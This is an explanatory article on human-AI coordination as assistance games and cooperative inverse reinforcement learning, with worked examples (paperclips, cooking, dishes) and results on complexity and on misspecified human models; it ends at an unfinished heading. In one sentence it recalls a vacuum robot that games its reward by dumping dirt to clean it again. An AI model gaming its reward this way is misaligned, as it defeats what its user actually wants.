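# Human-AI coordination as a single-agent control problem with an unknown human reward function

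## A team in which the AI controls one player

Human-AI coordination is the problem of choosing an AI system's actions when the result also depends on what a person does. For example, a coding assistant may edit a file that its user is also editing, or a household robot may set the table while someone else cooks. The person judges the result, but the AI doesn't initially know exactly what the person wants. Researchers often model this as a game in which both players earn the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. The game extends some older models of decision making and is easiest to understand through them.

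### From one decision-maker to two

The simplest of these models is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone, and a reward function assigns a number to each state and action. For a robot that vacuums two rooms, the eight states record where the robot is and which rooms are dirty. The robot can suck, change rooms or wait, and it gets a reward of 1 for every step that begins with both rooms clean. A policy is a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) in every state, such as "suck if this room is dirty, otherwise change rooms".

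The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, of its full amount. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. If clean rooms stay clean, a robot that waits in a clean flat gets a reward of 1 at every step, so the state's value under that policy is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest value.

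In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the full state. Suppose a robot has only a dirt sensor, which is right eight times out of ten. Starting from even odds, the robot should put the probability of dirt at 0.8 after one reading of "dirty" and at about 0.94 after a second. The robot's belief is its current probability distribution over what it cannot see. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) restates the classic result that an agent can act optimally using only its current belief, with no other record of the past. However, POMDPs are computationally much harder to solve than MDPs.

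In a decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP), several agents share one reward but observe different things. The puzzle task in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) has this structure. A human Helper sees the target arrangement, an AI Worker sees the available pieces, and neither has enough information to finish the puzzle alone.

### Who writes the policies

The definition of a Dec-POMDP does not specify where the policies come from. When two delivery robots meet in a corridor, they can pass each other if both keep left or both keep right, and an engineer who programs both robots can choose either convention. If a person replaces one of the robots, the engineer programs only the other one, and whether it should keep right depends on the person's habit, which the engineer did not choose.

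In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe the optimal policy pair as the best that the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned the reward. They concede that nobody can program a person to carry out the human's half, but they think the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, sort assistance problems by which policies the designer already has, the user's or the assistant's. If the designer has both, no policy is left to find and the model serves as a simulator. If the designer has only the user's policy, finding the assistant's is a single-agent problem, and if the designer has neither, both must be solved for at once. Most real products fit none of these cases well, because the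 designer neither knows the user's policy nor can set it, and so has to assume something about it. The designer can assume that the user follows a fixed rule or that the user adapts. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2021) assumes adaptation. In its setup, the designer controls only the first of two agents and does not know the joint reward function, while the second agent plays a best response, the policy that earns the most reward given the first agent's policy.

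Even a little prior agreement between the players can help a lot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives learning rules for both players of a repeated game and bounds how far they fall short of a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of a benchmark. Over T rounds, the bound grows roughly as T^(3/4) without prior agreement, but roughly as √T if the players first share a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. Over 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are 1,000 and 100 respectively. Both guarantees assume that the human follows the learning rule given for them, but users have their own habits. Usually, the partners have never trained together and have to find common ground while they work, a setting that *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* classes as ad hoc teamwork.

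### Why the reward belongs to the human

In the vacuum example the designer wrote the reward function by hand, and designers get this wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall a textbook case in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The designer wanted a clean floor, but the robot's optimal policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

Alternatively, the AI can infer the reward function from what people do. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), assumes that observed behaviour is optimal, or nearly so, and infers the reward function that the behaviour maximises. A robot that watches someone in the kitchen every morning will correctly infer that this person values coffee highly. But if the robot adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which doesn't help the person.

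The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) paper fixes the first flaw in IRL by giving the AI a single fixed objective, which is to maximize the human's reward. The AI has to learn what that reward consists of. If the person wants coffee, the robot succeeds when the person has it, and holding a cup itself is useful only as a step toward that. IRL's second flaw is harder to fix. It assumes that the person acts efficiently and alone, but a person whose AI is learning from them may slow down to teach it.

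This situation resembles the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the artificial case differs because the machine has no desires of its own. In their view, people could program in the correct reward function if they could write it down, so the problem comes entirely from the gap in information between the two parties. This assumes that a system ends up pursuing whatever reward function its makers install.

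Researchers also disagree about whether the two players should have exactly the same reward. Gori and colleagues define assistance as behaviour intended to maximise the user's reward, yet they prefer a more general model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward function. An assistant might, for example, look after a user's long-term interest while the user pursues a short-term gain. A model with one common reward cannot represent this conflict, so the designer has to decide beforehand whether that reward stands for what the user pursues now or for what would serve the user in the long term.

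### The assistance game defined

An assistance game is a two-player game in which the human and the AI receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. Formally, it is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the subscript R stands for "robot", the usual name for the AI player in this literature. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) implements an assistance game in the video game Minecraft, where the AI helps a person build a house whose design only the person knows. This example gives each symbol in the tuple a concrete meaning.

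| Symbol | Meaning | In the Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | the blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, the players' positions and what they carry |
| A_H, A_R | actions of the human and of the AI | do nothing, move, place a block, break a block |
| T | probability of the next state, given the state and both actions | the rules of the building game |
| Θ | possible values of the reward parameter θ | all possible goal houses, on the order of 10⁴⁰⁰ |
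| R | reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | +1 for a correct placement or break, −1 for an incorrect one |
| P₀ | prior distribution over the first state and θ | a house drawn at random from a dataset of houses |
| γ | discount factor | the weight on later blocks relative to earlier ones |

Play begins with a random draw of the first state s₀ and the reward parameter θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the AI does not, and θ keeps its value to the end. At each step t both players see the current state and choose their actions. Each then sees what the other chose, and both receive the reward r_t = R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ). A human policy π_H can use the whole history of states and actions together with θ, while an AI policy π_R can use only the history. A pair of policies is worth

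J(π_H, π_R) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the expectation runs over the prior, the transitions and any randomness in the policies themselves. Once the designer fixes an assumption about π_H, the AI is left with a POMDP in which θ is part of the hidden state.

The history in this definition contains states and actions but no rewards. The AI "receives" r_t only in the sense that r_t counts towards its score. If it could observe r_t at every step, it could use the rewards to learn about θ without studying the human. Instead, it has to learn about θ from the human's actions. Because both players share the reward, the human benefits when the AI understands θ, so teaching the AI can be worthwhile for the human without any extra term in the reward function.

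The definition also assumes that both players know P₀. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out that either player can therefore compute the AI's belief about θ under any given human policy, and that the human's best action generally depends on that belief. Very few users of a real assistant know what prior it started from or could do this calculation. Both players also see the full state of the world, an assumption the earlier analyses share, according to *Observation Interference* (2024).

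Other details vary between papers. In the CIRL paper, the human and the AI move simultaneously, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human move first and the AI respond after seeing that move. Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the human policy to depend only on the current state and θ. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which is about assistants that ask their users questions, splits the reward into a θ-dependent payoff for the final state and a cost for the actions both sides take along the way.

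### From hidden goals to assistance games

The idea of an assistant that serves a hidden goal is older than the game. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007) described an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state was the goal of the person being helped. A longer journal version with the same title (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) named the model a hidden-goal MDP. At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach on a computer. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but never the goal. The two take turns, and only the person's reward counts. Assistants built this way substantially reduced users' effort in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a folder-navigation task.

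The formal definition of a hidden-goal MDP includes the person's policy, along with the states and the transition rule. This policy is given, though it need not be a good one. In CIRL, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) instead solve for the human's policy as well as the AI's. They regard this as the crucial difference, because a person whose policy is given has no reason to teach the AI.

"Assistance game" later became the broader name. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, still offered "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning games" as a synonym, while extending the model to an AI that acts for several people with different wishes. A year later Hadfield-Menell treated CIRL as the base case of a wider class, with one human who fully knows the goal and whose goal never changes. Accounts of the origin still differ. Laidlaw and colleagues credit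 both the hidden-goal MDP and CIRL with introducing assistance games, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac trace them to CIRL. The older formulation is still used in practice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* starts with the assistance game, then fixes the user's policy to compute what the assistant should do, much as Fern and colleagues did.

### Paperclips and staples

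The CIRL paper has an example small enough that most of the theory can be tried on it by hand. A human needs office supplies, and an AI helps make them. The human moves first and makes two items, choosing from A_H = {(2,0), (1,1), (0,2)}, where each pair gives the number of paperclips and then staples. The AI then makes one batch from A_R = {(90,0), (50,50), (0,90)}, which contains 100 items if it makes both kinds and only 90 if it makes one kind. The game then ends.

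A state consists of the number of paperclips, the number of staples and the round, and the human starts with no stock of either. In the first round the game ignores whatever the AI does, and in the second it ignores the human. The reward parameter θ is the worth of one paperclip to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ, so that p paperclips and q staples earn

R = θp + (1 − θ)q.

The rewards from the two rounds add up without discounting (γ = 1). The prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

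Suppose θ is 0.7. The human's three options earn 1.4 for two paperclips, 1 for one of each and 0.6 for two staples. The AI's batches earn 63 for the paperclips, 50 for the mixture and 27 for the staples. An AI that knew θ would choose the paperclips, but this one has to choose using only the prior and the two items it saw the human make.

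## Treating the human as part of the environment

What the AI can infer from the two items depends on how the person decides what to make. If they always make the item they value more, the AI can infer from two paperclips that θ is at least one half, but if they use whatever material is closest, it can infer nothing about θ. The designer therefore has to assume some human policy π_H before the AI can learn anything from the human's action. Under that assumption, the person follows a fixed rule, so the AI can treat them as part of the environment, and only the AI has choices left to make.

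### From two players to one

Laidlaw and colleagues call the resulting problem an assistance POMDP. They credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that solving it amounts to finding a best response to the fixed human policy. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a game in which a person and a robot make a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. The person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes) but cannot tell the robot which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and both earn a reward of 1 if they complete the right recipe. In the simple version, the person chooses the next ingredient based only on the recipe and what is already prepared, without considering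 the robot's plans.

The designer starts by including θ in the state, so each state of the new problem is a pair (s, θ). In this example, s is the ingredients on the counter and θ is the recipe the person has in mind. The AI sees s but not θ, and θ never changes. With |S| world states and |Θ| possible reward parameters, the POMDP has |S| · |Θ| states.

Next, the human's action moves out of the list of choices and into the transition rule. In the game, the next state depends on both players' actions. In the POMDP the AI chooses only a_R, and π_H supplies a_H:

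P(s′, θ′, a_H | s, θ, a_R) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) · 1[θ′ = θ].

The last factor is 1 if θ′ equals θ and 0 otherwise. Summing over the human's actions gives an ordinary transition rule,

T̃(s′, θ | s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R).

Suppose that someone who wants soup adds tomatoes three times out of four at this point and bread otherwise. If the robot adds meat, the counter gains meat and tomatoes with probability 0.75, and meat and bread with probability 0.25. With the same counter and robot action, these probabilities would be different if the person wanted a sandwich. From the robot's perspective, the kitchen therefore follows one of two sets of transition probabilities, depending on which dish the person wants.

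The reward is an average of the same kind:

R̃(s, θ, a_R) = Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

After each step, the AI observes the new state s′ and the human's action a_H, but not θ or the reward. Textbook POMDPs usually make the observation depend on the new state and the agent's last action. To fit that format, the designer can include the human's last action in the state. The state must also account for the order of play. In the paperclip game, the human moves first, so the AI's state includes the items the human has just made.

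The AI's objective is now

J(π_R) = E[ R̃₀ + γR̃₁ + γ²R̃₂ + … ],

which is the game's J(π_H, π_R) with π_H held constant. A policy that maximises it is a best response to π_H. Nothing in the derivation is an approximation, and it doesn't require the human to be good at the task. The formulas work equally well for a Boltzmann-rational human, who picks better actions more often than worse ones but not always.

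The human policy helps determine the next state and the reward. It is also the AI's only source of evidence about θ, because the transition rule T is the same for every θ. If someone who wants soup is more likely to prepare tomatoes, a tomato on the counter raises the probability that the person wants soup. The solution is a plan with branches for what the human might do. In one plan described by Malik and colleagues, the robot prepares meat first. If the person then prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice, and if the person prepares tomatoes, the robot adds more tomatoes.

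Fern and colleagues also treat the person as part of the environment in their hidden-goal problems. If the assistant knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP whose transitions already include the person's next move. A hidden-goal problem is a collection of these MDPs, one for each goal and all with the same states. The assistant starts each episode in one of them and cannot see which.

### The best batch for a person who acts alone

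The paperclip game is now easy to solve if the human is literal, meaning that they act as if alone. A literal human makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each only if it is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero under the uniform prior. The values that follow come from working the example by hand, not from the CIRL paper.

The human earns 2θ or 2(1 − θ), whichever is larger, from their own two items. When θ is above 0.5, it averages 0.75, and the case below 0.5 is symmetric, so the human earns 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 on average in every version of the calculation.

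The worth of a batch is linear in θ, so its expected worth depends only on m, the mean of the AI's belief about θ. The expected worth is 90m for the paperclips, 50 for the mixture and 90(1 − m) for the staples, so the mixture is best when m is between 4/9 and 5/9.

An AI that ignores the human's action keeps m = 0.5. It makes the mixture, which earns 50, because either of the other batches would earn 45. The team gets 50 + 1.5 = 51.5.

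If the human makes two paperclips, an AI that responds to the action moves its mean to 0.75. It then makes 90 paperclips, which earn 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 on average. If the human makes two staples, the AI makes 90 staples, with the same expected reward. Adding the expected 1.5 from the human's two items, the team gets 67.5 + 1.5 = 69.0 on average.

If the AI knew θ, it would make the mixture whenever θ fell between 4/9 and 5/9, which has probability 1/9. Otherwise, the preferred item is worth 7/9 on average, so a batch of it earns an average of 90 × 7/9 = 70. The AI's expected reward is (1/9) × 50 + (8/9) × 70 = 67.78, and the team's is about 69.28.

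Watching the human make two items is worth 17.5 to the AI, and learning θ exactly would add only 0.28. The AI misses that 0.28 with people who are nearly indifferent between the two kinds of item. Someone with θ = 0.52 makes two paperclips, and the AI then makes 90 more, worth 46.8, when the mixture would have been worth 50. A literal human has no reason to make one of each instead, though a person who took the AI's reaction into account might.

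### A planner for both players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn the same kind of game into a different POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees what both players see, the state and the past actions, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a rule δ_H that assigns an action to every possible θ. In the cooking game, the rule might be to prepare bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, while the robot prepares bread in either case. The human takes the action that the rule assigns to their own θ. The coordinator sees this action and can eliminate every θ for which the rule prescribed a different one.

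Theorem 1 of "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that every CIRL game has a coordinator POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and that for any pair of policies in the game, some coordinator policy earns the same discounted reward. The construction uses a general method from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013). In most Dec-POMDPs, the coordinator's hidden state must include everything each player has privately observed, and this record grows at every step. In a CIRL game, the only private information is θ, which the human learns once at the start, so the hidden state stays small.

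As in any POMDP, the coordinator needs only the current belief to act optimally. It follows (Corollary 1) that there is an optimal pair of policies for the human and the AI that depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ, except that the human's policy also depends on θ itself.

The coordinator has far more actions to choose from than the AI in the assistance POMDP does. Suppose there are four possible goals and each player has five actions. A rule for the human assigns an action to each goal, so there are 5⁴ = 625 rules. Combining each rule with each of the AI's five actions gives the coordinator 5⁴ × 5 = 3,125 choices per step, while the AI in the assistance POMDP has five. With ten goals, the coordinator would have nearly 49 million choices and the AI would still have five.

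| | Assistance POMDP | Coordinator POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Who plans | the AI | an imagined planner for both players |
| Human policy | an input | part of the solution |
| Choices per step | \|A_R\| | \|A_H\|^\|Θ\| · \|A_R\| |
| With 4 goals and 5 actions each | 5 | 3,125 |
| Basic hidden state | (s, θ) | (s, θ) |
| Solution | best response to π_H | optimal pair of policies |

Only the assistance POMDP describes an AI that controls one player. The coordinator's solution includes instructions for the person, and it is guaranteed to achieve its full value only if the designer can program the person to follow them. With four goals and five actions, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 rules that give every goal its own action, and any of them lets the AI learn the goal after one step. If those actions yield the same reward, all 120 rules are equally good for the coordinator, but the AI will misread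 a person who follows a rule other than the one it expects.

The coordinator's value is still useful as an upper limit, since no policy pair can beat it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* uses a similar benchmark, comparing its learners with the best pair of rules in hindsight, one from goals to human actions and the other from human actions to assistant actions. However, an engineer who can ship only the AI needs to know how much reward it gets with the policy users actually follow.

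### What the human policy has to include

The assistance POMDP is exact only if π_H is the person's real policy. In the paperclip game, an AI with the wrong π_H can do worse than one that ignores the human. Suppose the person makes two of the item they value *less*, expecting the AI to make the other item because it can produce more. An AI that assumes people make the item they prefer will then make 90 of the wrong item. The human's items earn 0.5 on average and the AI's earn 90 × 0.25 = 22.5, for a total of 23.0. That is less than half of the 51.5 that an AI would get by ignoring the human. If the AI knew about this habit, it would make the other item and the team would get 68.0.

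The human's policy also has to stay fixed, but a fixed policy can still describe someone who remembers what has happened, gets tired and changes their approach, if the designer knows the rule for these changes and adds the relevant memory, m, to the state. The state becomes (s, θ, m), the human acts according to π_H(a_H | s, θ, m), and a further rule updates m after each step. The AI may be able to infer m from the shared history, or m may be as hidden as θ. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a simple case, in which the human does nothing until some time and then communicates the whole reward function in a single turn. Here m only has to track the time, and the AI's belief doesn't change until the human communicates.

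Laidlaw and colleagues leave memory out of their definition, but in their own Minecraft data, a model with access to the history predicted people's actions better than one without. They cite the CIRL paper for the claim that some optimal human policy depends only on the state and θ. Corollary 1 of that paper doesn't establish this, because its optimal policies can also depend on the AI's belief.

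The difference matters even in a simple game. A person and an AI clear up after dinner in ten identical rounds. In each round the person either dries a plate, which is worth 1, or points to the cupboard where plates belong, which earns nothing by itself. At the same time, the AI puts a plate in one of two cupboards and earns 1 for the team if it picks the right one, though it never sees the reward. At first both cupboards are equally likely. If the person never points, drying earns 10 and the AI gets about half of its plates right, for an expected total of 15. If the person points in every round, the total is 9.5. Pointing once and then drying plates does better, with 0.5 + 9 × 2 = 18.5. In the best plan, the AI starts with the left cupboard, and the person points in the first round only if plates belong in the right one. The total is then 20 if they belong on the left and 18 if they belong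 on the right, or 19 on average. But the state is the same in every round, so a policy that depends only on the state and θ cannot stop pointing once the AI has learned where plates belong. It can at most point with a constant probability for each cupboard. The best such policy never points for the left cupboard and points about 29 per cent of the time for the right one, for an average total of about 16.9. A human policy that ignores both history and the AI's belief is therefore a modelling assumption, perhaps a sensible one, that does not follow from optimal play.

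Adding the AI's belief to the state creates a new difficulty because, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the way the belief changes depends on the entire human policy and not only on the action the human took. The CIRL paper gives an example from the paperclip game, in which a human makes two staples only if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips only if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If this person makes two staples, the AI's mean estimate of θ is 1/6, whereas it would be 1/4 if the literal human had made them. To interpret one action, the AI has to know what the person would have done for every other θ.

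People who learn about the AI from its behaviour can also fit into a POMDP, as long as the way they learn stays the same. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski study human-AI teams in which both players reason about each other. They model the players as Bayesian best responders, who keep beliefs about their partner and choose the best action given those beliefs. The AI's problem then reduces to a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, whose hidden state includes unknown features of the model as well as the situation. The AI has to track the human's beliefs as they change.

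A human who anticipates the AI's actions is harder to treat as part of the environment. Malik and colleagues consider a human who picks the action with the highest expected value given the robot's future plan. If the designer changes that plan, the human's actions change, even if the robot has not yet done anything different. The transition probabilities then depend on the robot's whole plan, so the designer cannot specify them before solving the problem, and the problem is no longer an ordinary POMDP. Malik and colleagues solve it by working backwards from the final step, so that at each stage they already have the robot's later plan and can compute the human's response to it. This leaves only the robot's actions to search over and reduces the computation in a planning step by a factor on the order of |A_H|^|Θ|, or 625 in the example with four goals. The method still requires the designer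 to know how the human responds to the robot's plan.

Hadfield-Menell's thesis similarly describes the model of a human who reacts only to the state and θ as useful but "wrong in potentially meaningful ways", partly because different human policies can lead to very different results for the team.

### How hard the problems are to solve

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the problem's size. For a problem in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in PSPACE needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. NEXP contains problems for which even checking a solution may take exponential time. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Bernstein and colleagues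 (2000) proved the result for Dec-POMDPs in the table below, and Fern and colleagues give or prove the others.

| Problem, with a limited number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| General Dec-POMDP | NEXP-complete |
| General POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| POMDP in a deterministic world | NP-complete |
| Hidden-goal problem, even in a deterministic world | PSPACE-complete |
| Helper-action problem in a random world | PSPACE-complete |
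| Helper-action problem in a deterministic world, with a bounded number of acceptable actions, minimising the worst case | NP-complete |
| The same with one acceptable action for each state and goal | polynomial time |

General algorithms for Dec-POMDPs take doubly exponential time, so reducing a CIRL game to a POMDP saves a great deal of computation. This saving depends on θ being the only private information. In the games of *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, both players can keep making private observations, and finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general. If the human's policy is fixed, the AI still faces a POMDP in these games, because the hidden state can include the human's private observations, but that state could be very large.

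A hidden goal makes a deterministic world harder than an ordinary POMDP with deterministic rules, because the human's policy can be random even if the world is not. Fern and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a task for a person and an assistant. Each clause of the formula is a possible goal, and the person secretly draws one. The two then take turns setting variables to true or false, with the person flipping a coin each time, and the team earns a reward of 1 if the chosen clause is true at the end. The assistant can guarantee that reward if and only if the whole formula is true, and deciding whether it is true is PSPACE-complete. Fern and colleagues call such tasks "quite pathological" because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. The actions of most people looking for a folder reveal much more about their goal.

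In a helper-action problem, the assistant offers help with one action at each step, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If the action suits the person's goal, the person takes it and the team earns a reward of 1. Otherwise the person ignores the offer without penalty. These problems are still PSPACE-complete in a random world, but a simple method does well on them. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the person has done, and suggests the action whose matching goals on that list have the greatest total prior probability.

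Each rejected suggestion removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the goals that fit the suggestion held at least half of it, they are all ruled out. If they held less than half, the goals that fit the person's actual action hold no more than that, and only those goals remain. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant makes at most ten wrong suggestions, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. More generally, the expected number of wrong suggestions is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures the initial uncertainty in bits. Fern and colleagues construct a problem with 1,024 goals in which every assistant makes at least five wrong suggestions on average. If each goal has only one acceptable action in each state, the simple method is optimal.

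These guarantees assume a person who is competent without help and accepts every useful offer. If someone ignored a useful offer because they were busy, the assistant would rule out their real goal.

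## Inferring the goal from what the human does

Every AI that infers goals from actions depends on a model of how the human's goals lead to actions. If that model is wrong, the AI can misread the human, as when an assistant misreads a busy user. It can become overconfident, or infer the wrong goal however long it watches.

### How an action changes the belief

If the AI's belief is b(θ) and the human takes action a_H in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

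b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ).

The symbol ∝ means that the AI does this multiplication for every θ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The transition rule T cancels out, so only the human model determines how strongly the evidence supports each θ.

In the cooking game, someone who wants soup adds tomatoes three times out of four. Suppose the designer believes that someone who wants a sandwich adds tomatoes by mistake one time in twenty. If the AI starts from even odds, one tomato makes soup 0.75/0.05 = 15 times as likely as a sandwich, so the AI is about 94 per cent sure of soup. If the designer thinks such mistakes happen one time in four, the same tomato makes the AI only 75 per cent sure. If the designer thinks they never happen, the AI becomes certain of soup and stays certain, because the probability of a sandwich is now zero and multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

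### A wrong guess about reliability

The Boltzmann model avoids these zeros. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards, for a person whose goal is θ. The model is

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more and more reliably. For any β above zero, a costly mistake is less likely than a cheap one. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, note that the same formula follows from theories in which thinking has a cost, and that it has repeatedly proved useful as a model of human choice.

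How much the AI learns from a single action depends on β. In a small example, there are two possible goals and two actions. Under the first goal, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, and under the second goal these values are swapped. The AI starts by treating the two goals as equally likely. A person with the first goal chooses A with probability e^β/(e^β + 1), and after seeing A once, the AI should assign the same probability to the first goal. That probability is 95 per cent when β = 3 and 62 per cent when β = 0.5.

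Suppose the person's β is 0.5 but the AI assumes it is 3. The person chooses the worse action 38 per cent of the time, and whenever their first action is a mistake, the AI assigns 95 per cent probability to the wrong goal. Suppose the AI then has an option that earns 1 if its best guess is right and loses 5 if it is wrong. The option looks worth taking because the AI calculates an expected gain of about 0.72, but the guess is right only 62 per cent of the time, so the option loses 1.27 on average.

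More data helps only slowly. Each A multiplies the AI's odds on the first goal by e^β, using the β it assumes, and each B divides them by e^β, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If the AI assumes β = 3 for a person whose β is 0.5, then after six As and four Bs it is 99.8 per cent sure of the first goal, when it should be 73 per cent sure. About 13 per cent of the time, at least six of this person's first ten actions are mistakes, which leaves the AI almost certain of the wrong goal. Underestimating β is safer but wastes time. An AI that assumes β = 0.5 needs six As from a person with β = 3 to become as sure as it should have been after one.

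With enough observations, the human will have chosen the better action more often, and the AI will infer the right goal whatever positive β it assumed. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove general results of this kind for an AI with unlimited data. An AI that assumes the Boltzmann model with the wrong β still learns a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, but it gets the scale wrong. If it assumes β is 3 and the true value is 0.5, it infers that differences in value are a sixth of their real size. This is harmless when the AI only ranks policies by the inferred reward, but not when it must also weigh that reward against a cost it already knows, such as the price of an ingredient.

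A wrong β is the only error in the Boltzmann model that is sure to leave the full ranking of policies correct. An AI that needs only the best policy can tolerate more errors. Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann model still leads to the right optimal policies if the person takes every action sometimes and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. A habit that makes someone choose the worse action 55 per cent of the time breaks this condition, and the AI grows more certain of the wrong goal the longer it watches. If the AI instead models people as perfectly optimal, any error in that model can lead it to the wrong policies.

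Inference under all the standard human models also fails if the AI assumes the wrong discount factor. Suppose someone takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 three steps later. If their discount factor γ is 0.7, this makes sense, because the later reward is worth 2 × 0.7³, or about 0.69. An AI that assumes γ = 0.9 will conclude that the person values the later reward at no more than 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. These theorems count even a tiny error as a failure, because they require the AI to get exactly the right optimal policies or ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between the inferred and the true reward function, which is zero only if both rank all policies alike. They conclude that very mild errors in the human model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

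### One behaviour, many goals

Learning the human model from behaviour along with the goal may not avoid these errors, because different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. In the two-goal example, someone with the first goal and β = 0.5 chooses A 62 per cent of the time. So does someone with the second goal and β = −0.5, who tends to choose what they like less. If the AI initially considers both values of β equally likely, its belief about the goal stays at 50 per cent however many choices it observes.

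Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for any behaviour at all. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into a policy and so includes all of the person's biases. They also assume that the AI already knows the policy perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy, because some planner leads from that reward function to that behaviour. For someone who sleeps through the alarm every morning, at least three explanations fit:

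- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and plans as badly as possible.

An AI that cannot choose between reward functions may do very badly. Adapting a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the AI follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function.

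Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function. All three explanations of the sleeper are close to the shortest possible, because a program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of them. A realistic explanation would also have to record which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it longer, and support the conjecture with evidence that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. They also show, without relying on the conjecture, that reversing both the reward function and the planner changes the length of the program very little, so preferring the simplest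 explanation cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

However, people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and suggest building some of these into the AI. In the two-goal example, it is enough to assume that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann think a promising approach is to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the behaviour of a biased agent.

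Data from other tasks can help too. If someone plays a game whose rules fix the goal, and chooses the better of two moves 62 per cent of the time when their values differ by 1, the AI can estimate that β is about 0.5. To use this estimate in the kitchen, it has to assume that the person is equally reliable in both places. The theorem allows any planner, and each assumption of this kind rules some out. None of these assumptions comes from the behaviour the AI is trying to explain, so the designer has to defend them on other grounds.

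### People who are still learning what they like

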